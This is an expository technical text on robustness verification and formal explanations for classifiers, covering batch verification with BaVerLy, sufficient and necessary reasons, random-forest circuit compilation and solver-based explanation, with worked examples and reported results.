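Splitting a question can produce thousands of calls, and a robustness test on a set of images requires at least one call per image. If the calls involve similar calculations, a verifier can share some of the work between them. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) introduces BaVerLy, a tool that does this for images with the same label.

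BaVerLy verifies each image's neighbourhood separately through the network's first layers and then joins the neighbourhoods, because later layers often produce more similar values for images of the same class. Merging the neighbourhoods into one large box at the input would include too many unrelated inputs. In the MNIST test set of handwritten digits, even the two closest images differ by 0.33 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the permitted changes are usually much smaller.

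The network y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁) shows the idea on a small scale. Suppose it now accepts when y is at least 0.25, and each input may change by up to 0.05. Here are the possible outputs of its two hidden units for three accepted instances:

| Instance | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 |

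The first two instances differ, but their ranges after the first layer are identical. One check of the final sum shows that y is at least 0.3 for both, which proves both robust. If the third instance is added to the group, the solver finds a possible rejection with the first unit at 0.2.

To identify which instance caused the failure, BaVerLy gives each one a yes-or-no variable and requires exactly one to be "yes", so the solver must choose a single instance's ranges. In the example, the solution sets the variable for (0.5, 0.2) to "yes". BaVerLy then verifies that instance on its own, starting from the first layer, because the ranges may include combinations that no input produces. Here the failure is real, since the network rejects (0.45, 0.25). The solver sets the variable for (0.5, 0.2) to "no" and continues with the other two instances without starting again.

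BaVerLy groups images that activate mostly the same ReLUs, because a ReLU that is active for one image and inactive for another can't be fixed for the whole group, which may make the solver's work harder. To compare images, it runs each one through the network and records each ReLU as active (1) or inactive (0). The patterns 110100 and 011100, for example, differ in two places.

The best group size depends on the images. Verifying a large group saves more work if it succeeds but fails more often. BaVerLy tries different sizes, measures how many images it proves robust per second, and increasingly chooses the sizes that have worked well.

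On networks for digits and colour photographs, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying images one by one. It reduced the average time for a set of images from 13 hours to 5, and in the best case from 24 hours to 6. It gives the same answers as complete verification of each image separately. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that learning the group size made BaVerLy 2.5 times as fast. They expect the method to work for other properties whose inputs can be divided into separate regions.

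### Growing a safe neighbourhood

A single distance ε applies to every feature, so the most sensitive features limit how far all the others may vary. Giving each feature its own range can make the neighbourhood larger and more informative.

When the neuron's features can take any value between 0 and 1, its margin at (A, B, C) = (1, 1, 1) is 0.53. Lowering A and B by 0.25 each reduces the margin by 0.525, so the label is safe within a distance of 0.25. Lowering C only raises the score, so C can take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the safe region four times as large. The larger region also shows that the decision doesn't depend on C, which agrees with the decision's only sufficient reason, A = 1 and B = 1.

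For a network, we can find such a region by calling a verifier in a loop. We start with a small safe box and run the verifier on a larger one. If the verifier proves the larger box safe, we keep it and try to extend it again. If it returns a counterexample, we try a smaller extension or extend the box along a different feature. The tool MaRVeL uses a loop of this kind, in which an optimiser proposes the neighbourhoods.

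In the example, the verifier would accept extending C down to 0. It would reject extending A from 0.75 down to 0.7, because the neuron rejects (0.7, 0.75, 1), which scores only about 0.47.

Each accepted box comes with a proof, so we can stop the loop at any time and still have a safe region. But a region that can't grow in any direction isn't necessarily the largest possible. If we had started at the instance itself and lowered A as far as possible, to about 0.54, we couldn't then have lowered B.

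## Listing every shortest way to flip a decision, 2020 to 2026

The minimum change required, r(x), is the number of features that must change to flip a label, but it doesn't identify them. In an example from Shih and colleagues, a naive Bayes classifier decides whether a university admits a student. It uses four yes-or-no features and rejects both of these students:

| Student | Work experience | First-time applicant | Passed entrance exam | Good grades | Single changes that lead to admission |
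|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes | work experience, or a pass in the exam |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no | good grades, or a first-time application |

For both students, r(x) is 1. Student 1 could pursue two options, but Student 2 could pursue only one, because nobody who has applied before can become a first-time applicant.

The two features that could be changed to get student 1 admitted also help explain why she was rejected. The classifier rejects every student who has no work experience and failed the exam, so these two facts are a sufficient reason for her rejection. Each fact is also a necessary reason on its own, because changing either one gets her admitted.

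### Sufficient and necessary reasons for one patient

Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, use a classifier that judges from age, weight and blood type whether a patient is susceptible to a disease. Their patient, Susan, is at least 55, overweight and has blood type A. The classifier's answer is "yes". For patients aged 55 or over, its answers are:

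| Weight | Type A | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over | yes (Susan) | yes | yes | yes |
| Normal | yes | yes | no | no |
| Under | yes | yes | yes | no |

If Susan were under 55 and otherwise the same, the answer would be "no".

Every answer in the type A column is "yes", so Susan's age and blood type together guarantee the label. Every answer in the top row is also "yes", so her age and weight guarantee it too. Her age alone doesn't, since a patient of normal weight with type O gets a "no". Her weight and blood type don't guarantee it without her age. She therefore has two sufficient reasons:

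- age at least 55 and blood type A
- age at least 55 and overweight

To flip the label, a change must break both sufficient reasons, because either one would still guarantee a "yes". Age appears in both, so changing it can be enough. If her age stays the same, both her blood type and her weight must change. This gives two necessary reasons:

- age at least 55
- blood type A or overweight

The same relationship holds for any classifier. Each necessary reason shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason, and removing any feature from it would break this property. The reverse is also true, so a complete list of either kind is enough to work out the other. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this in 2020, calling a sufficient reason an "abductive explanation" and a necessary reason a "contrastive explanation".

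Other researchers use "necessary" differently. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) applies the term to conditions for a whole class instead of one instance. It also discusses a definition under which a feature is necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, as Susan's age does.

Darwiche and Hirth introduced the complete reason in 2020, which combines all of an instance's reasons in one formula. For Susan it is

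age ≥ 55 and (blood type A or overweight).

The two parts joined by "and" are her necessary reasons. Multiplying out the brackets gives her sufficient reasons. The complete reason is the weakest condition that guarantees the label and is built only from the instance's own feature values, joined by "and" and "or".

### From the complete reason to the minimum change

The minimum change required is the length of the shortest necessary reason. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, published in 2026, Ji and Darwiche calculate it from the formula for the complete reason by finding the fewest features that must change to make that formula false. A single feature value takes one change. An "and" takes the smallest number needed by any of its parts, because one false part makes it false. An "or" takes the sum of its parts' numbers, because all of its parts must be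 false.

| Part of Susan's complete reason | Calculation | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| age ≥ 55 | one value | 1 |
| blood type A or overweight | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| the whole formula | smaller of 1 and 2 | 1 |

The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the formula and also records which sets of features achieve the minimum. For Susan, the only such set contains just her age.

The sum is correct only if the parts of an "or" have no features in common. The three-feature neuron shows what can go wrong. Its complete reason at (A, B, C) = (1, 1, 0) is that at least two of the conditions "A is 1", "B is 1" and "C is 0" hold. Written as "A and B are 1, or A is 1 and C is 0, or B is 1 and C is 0", the formula gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is too high because the parts share features. An equivalent formula is

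(A is 1 or B is 1) and (A is 1 or C is 0) and (B is 1 or C is 0).

Here, no "or" repeats a feature. Each bracket needs two changes, which gives the correct answer, 2.

### Why breaking a necessary reason may not be enough

For features with two values, there is only one way to change each of them. Susan's blood type and weight have more, so there are six ways to violate "blood type A or overweight". The table shows that three of them flip the label:

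- normal weight with type AB
- normal weight with type O
- underweight with type O

The other three leave the answer at "yes". A necessary reason guarantees only that at least one way of violating it flips the decision, which is enough to calculate r(x) but not to list the changes.

Ji and Darwiche therefore define a general reason, which allows sets of values as long as each set includes the instance's own value. Susan's is

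age ≥ 55 and (type A, B or AB, or weight over or normal) and (type A or B, or weight over or under).

This formula covers all nine "yes" entries in the table, while the complete reason covers only six. For instance, the formula includes patients of normal weight with type B.

From the general reason, one can derive general necessary reasons. If exactly the features in such a reason change and violate it, the label always flips. Susan has three:

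| General necessary reason | Changes that violate it |
|---|---|
| age ≥ 55 | under 55 |
| type A, B or AB, or overweight | type O with normal weight or underweight |
| type A or B, or overweight or underweight | type AB or O with normal weight |

The last two rows together cover the three changes in the list above. The middle row comes from combining the two brackets of the general reason. For a patient with type O, one bracket requires the weight to be over or normal and the other requires it to be over or under, so only "over" satisfies both.

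The 2026 algorithm lists only the shortest flips by discarding conditions on larger sets of features before combining the rest. For Susan, this leaves only her age. The violations of the shortest general necessary reasons are exactly the shortest ways to flip a decision.

If every feature has two values, the complete and general reasons are the same. The difference matters most when numbers are divided into ranges, as in tree ensembles. An example in *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) uses numbered ranges of age and body mass index (BMI). The general reason is "age in range 2 or 3 and BMI in range 3 or 4, or age in range 3 and BMI in range 2, 3 or 4". A complete reason could include only the one range containing each of the patient's values.

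### Turning a random forest into circuits

These calculations need a formula for each class, which is harder to get from a random forest than from a single tree. In the forests studied here, each tree votes for a class and the class with the most votes wins. Turning one tree into a circuit is easy, so the difficulty comes from counting the votes.

SAT encodings usually count votes with helper variables. These work for a solver, but the resulting formula no longer describes the class in terms of the features alone. It can be false for an instance that belongs to the class if the helper variables have the wrong values. Without helper variables, expressing a majority in the clause form that SAT solvers use takes exponentially many clauses.

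Ji and Darwiche instead use a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length. Each comparison puts the larger of two values first. Here is one for four trees, of which the second and fourth vote for the class:

| Comparison | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
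| Positions 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positions 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positions 2 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positions 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After sorting, position k holds a 1 exactly when the class has at least k votes. For zeros and ones, the larger of two values is their "or" and the smaller is their "and". The same network can therefore sort circuits instead of votes. If the inputs are the trees' circuits, position 2 of the output holds a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the four trees choose the class. With two classes, a tied instance satisfies both class formulas. Fewer than 1% of the tested instances belonged to more than one class.

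With three or more classes, a class's own votes don't determine whether it wins. Suppose class 1 gets four of ten votes. It wins if the other two classes get three each, but it loses if they get one and five. The method therefore compares classes in pairs. Class i has at least as many votes as class j exactly when

votes for i + trees that do not vote for j ≥ number of trees.

In the losing case, class 1 passes the comparison with class 2, since 4 + 9 = 13, but fails the comparison with class 3, since 4 + 5 = 9. A sorting network handles each comparison, and an "and" gate combines the results. All the comparisons apply to the same input, which avoids the error of earlier tools that checked pairs of classes separately.

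The circuits are compact but lack the structure needed to find complete and general reasons quickly. A slower version of the method runs the sorting networks on decision graphs, which branch on feature values but may test features in a different order on each path. Each comparison combines two graphs into two new ones, their "or" and their "and". During this step, the program tracks which feature values are still possible on the current path, so that later tests exclude values already ruled out. Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on the running time, so they measure it in experiments.

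### Results on 19 datasets

They tested forests of 9 to 100 trees, with a maximum depth of 4, on 19 datasets. For each dataset, they explained up to 100 test instances. Compiling the decision graphs took between 0.5 and 3,155 seconds per class. These five datasets show how much the results vary:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Compilation per class | Mean r(x) | Shortest general necessary reasons per decision | Time to find them |
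|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 3.9 s | 1.00 | 1.7 | 0.001 s |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 100 | 0.5 s | 1.90 | 2.6 | 0.0001 s |
| appendicitis | 7 | 100 | 2,056 s | 1.88 | 19.8 | 1.9 s |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 455 s | 1.73 | 7.7 | 0.2 s |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 3,155 s | 1.41 | 7.6 | 3.7 s |

The number of trees doesn't predict compilation time well. The wine forest had only 25 trees but took the longest, while a forest with 100 trees took half a second. The compact circuits were much easier to build, and the slowest 1,000-tree forest took 324 seconds, but they don't support fast calculation of reasons.

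Across the 19 datasets, the mean minimum change was between 1.00 and 1.90. A mean of 1.00 implies that each decision tested could be flipped with a single change, since none can need fewer. The counts of reasons provide information that r(x) doesn't. For example, the appendicitis and mofn-3-7-10 forests have almost the same mean r(x), but a decision has about 20 shortest general necessary reasons in one and fewer than three in the other.

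Listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision took less than a second on average for 15 of the datasets. Ionosphere was by far the slowest, at 77 seconds per decision, because its decisions had an average of 761 sufficient reasons. They also had about 778 necessary reasons, which took only 2.9 seconds to list. Lists this long are impractical to read, so the shortest flips are more useful.

A person may also want to reach a particular class, not just leave the current one. To find the changes that would do this, the program lists the necessary reasons for not being in the target class. On the seven datasets used for this test, a decision had on average between 2.5 and 96 such reasons per target, and listing them took at most 0.25 seconds. An earlier method merges all the other classes into one, which would miss changes that lead to a tie between the target and another class.

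### Finding one reason with a solver

Someone who needs only one reason for one decision can avoid compilation. A common method starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing a feature, it uses a solver to check whether any values of the free features can change the label. If not, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the method fixes it again.

Suppose the method frees Susan's weight first. Her age and blood type still guarantee a "yes", so her weight stays free. Freeing her blood type as well allows normal weight with type O, which gives a "no", so the method fixes her blood type again. The same happens with her age. After three checks, the method has found the sufficient reason "age at least 55 and blood type A". If it had started with her blood type, it would have found the other sufficient reason.

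One pass is enough, because a feature that must stay fixed now must also stay fixed later, when more features are free. The result contains no unneeded features, but it may not be the shortest sufficient reason, which is much harder to find.

A similar loop finds one necessary reason. It starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, as long as changing the features still free can flip the label. If it fixes Susan's age first, it ends with weight and blood type, a necessary reason of length two, even though changing her age alone would have flipped the label. A single necessary reason therefore gives only an upper bound on r(x).

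Each check can take several solver calls if there are more than two classes. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a method for tree ensembles that compares the original class with each rival separately. With ten digits and 784 pixels, one explanation can take up to 784 × 9 = 7,056 calls. In each call, an optimising solver computes the largest lead a rival can get.

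Hu and colleagues speed this up in two ways. They replace trees with rules, which add a weight to a class's score whenever all their conditions hold. They also ask only whether a rival can match or overtake the original class, instead of finding its largest lead. This yes-or-no question suits a SAT solver but requires whole-number weights, so they round the weights to one or two decimal places and multiply by 10 or 100. These are the average times for one sufficient reason on images of handwritten digits:

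| Ensemble | Weights | Average time | Effect of rounding on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | original | 3,773 s | none |
| Trees | one decimal place | 144 s | at most 0.1 points |
| Rules | original | 3,286 s | none |
| Rules | two decimal places | 1,064 s | at most 0.1 points |
| Rules | one decimal place | 24 s | 2.3 to 4.9 points lower |

The averages cover only explanations that finished, and they combine ensembles of different sizes. The fastest option also loses the most accuracy. Rounding the trees may be the better compromise, since one rounded ensemble averaged 39 seconds per image and kept its 95.7% accuracy. As with rounded neurons, the explanations hold for the rounded ensemble but may not hold for the original.

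Explanations took far less time on 21 smaller datasets. Those for tree ensembles took an average of 0.72 seconds, and those for rules took 0.09 seconds with the original weights and 0.01 seconds with weights given to one decimal place.

For neural networks, each check is a verification query in which the free features range over all their values, and tools such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou can answer such queries. Each feature that stays free enlarges the set of inputs that later checks must cover. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and *FAME* (2026) both use abstraction, which replaces exact reasoning about a network with something simpler. If the simpler version allows every output that the original can produce, any features that fix the label in the simpler version also fix it in the original. The reverse isn't always true, so an explanation found this way can include features that aren't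 needed to fix the label in the original network.

Programs that produce such explanations can also contain bugs. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, has published test files for PyXAI, a tool that explains tree-based classifiers. The files address problems that Huang, Izza and colleagues reported in 2025, including one with the rule for breaking ties. Hu and colleagues left PyXAI out of their comparison because of its documented defects.

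### Ranges instead of exact values

A sufficient reason can be correct but too narrow to be useful. If a patient's height of 1.82 metres and weight of 90 kilograms guarantee a diagnosis, that reason does not apply to someone who is 1.81 metres tall. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) look for the widest ranges of feature values that still guarantee the label in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*.

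In one example, a classifier predicts a high risk of disease for people who are at least 60 years old and weigh at least 80 kilograms. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kilograms. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kilograms, the widest explanation is "age 60 to 80 and weight 80 to 150". This covers a third of the age range and 70% of the weight range, or about 23% of all combinations.

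To find such an explanation, one solver proposes the largest box of inputs that contains the patient and that no known counterexample rules out. Another solver checks whether any input in the box gets a different label. In the example, the search could go like this:

| Proposed ages | Proposed weights | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80 | 50 to 150 | a lighter patient has low risk, so exclude weights below 80 |
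| 20 to 80 | 80 to 150 | a younger patient has low risk, so exclude ages below 60 |
| 60 to 80 | 80 to 150 | no counterexample |

The last box must be the largest possible, because every larger one contained a counterexample. The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features and thresholds.

Izza and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets. For random forests, the widest explanations covered at least twice as much of the input space as ordinary ranges on half of the datasets, and over ten times as much on one. Finding the widest explanations took an average of 0.14 to 196 seconds with a mixed-integer solver, while finding ordinary ranges took less than a second. Average coverage ranged from 3.5% on the wine data to 53.6% on a dataset about cars. These percentages give all input combinations equal weight, although the researchers note that the method can also use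 the distribution of the training data.

### How large and how plausible a change is

Counting features gives every change the same weight, however large or unlikely it is. Two patients aged 56 and 90 who otherwise match Susan both have r(x) = 1, but the first is two years too old for a "no" and the second is more than 35 years too old. In the random-forest experiments, a feature could also move from one end of its range to the other and count as one change. A mean below 2 therefore doesn't show that small measurement errors would flip the decisions.

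The count is still a good measure when what matters is how many entries in a record are wrong. A mistake in Susan's recorded age could flip her result, but no mistake in her blood type alone could.

The list of necessary reasons is more useful for advice than the count. Susan can't change her age or blood type, and neither of her necessary reasons involves weight alone, so she can't flip the decision by losing weight. If she knew only that r(x) = 1, she might think a "no" was easy to get.

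One can also build this into the calculation by giving each feature a penalty for changing. If age and blood type have infinite penalties and weight has a penalty of 1, then "blood type A or overweight" has a penalty of infinity + 1. The penalty for the whole formula is the smaller of two infinite values, so every change that flips the decision has an infinite penalty. These penalties can't depend on how far a feature moves, because the complete reason records only whether the feature keeps its original value.

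*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) studies a different query, finding the smallest necessary reasons when the changed input must lie within a given distance of the original. If Susan were 70 and her age could vary by at most ten years, changing her age alone would no longer flip the decision. Izza and colleagues apply ranges to necessary reasons as well, which shows how far a feature must move. For the decision to change, their 65-year-old patient would have to be under 60, or weigh less than 80 kilograms instead of 85.

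A small change can still produce an impossible input. Gorji and Rubin addressed this in 2022 with sufficient reasons that account for constraints on the inputs. Suppose that in the neuron's real inputs, B is always 1 when A is 1. At (1, 1, 0), "A is 1" is then a sufficient reason by itself, because it guarantees two of the three conditions. The constraint also rules out the change to (1, 0, 1), so the shortest flips are (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0).
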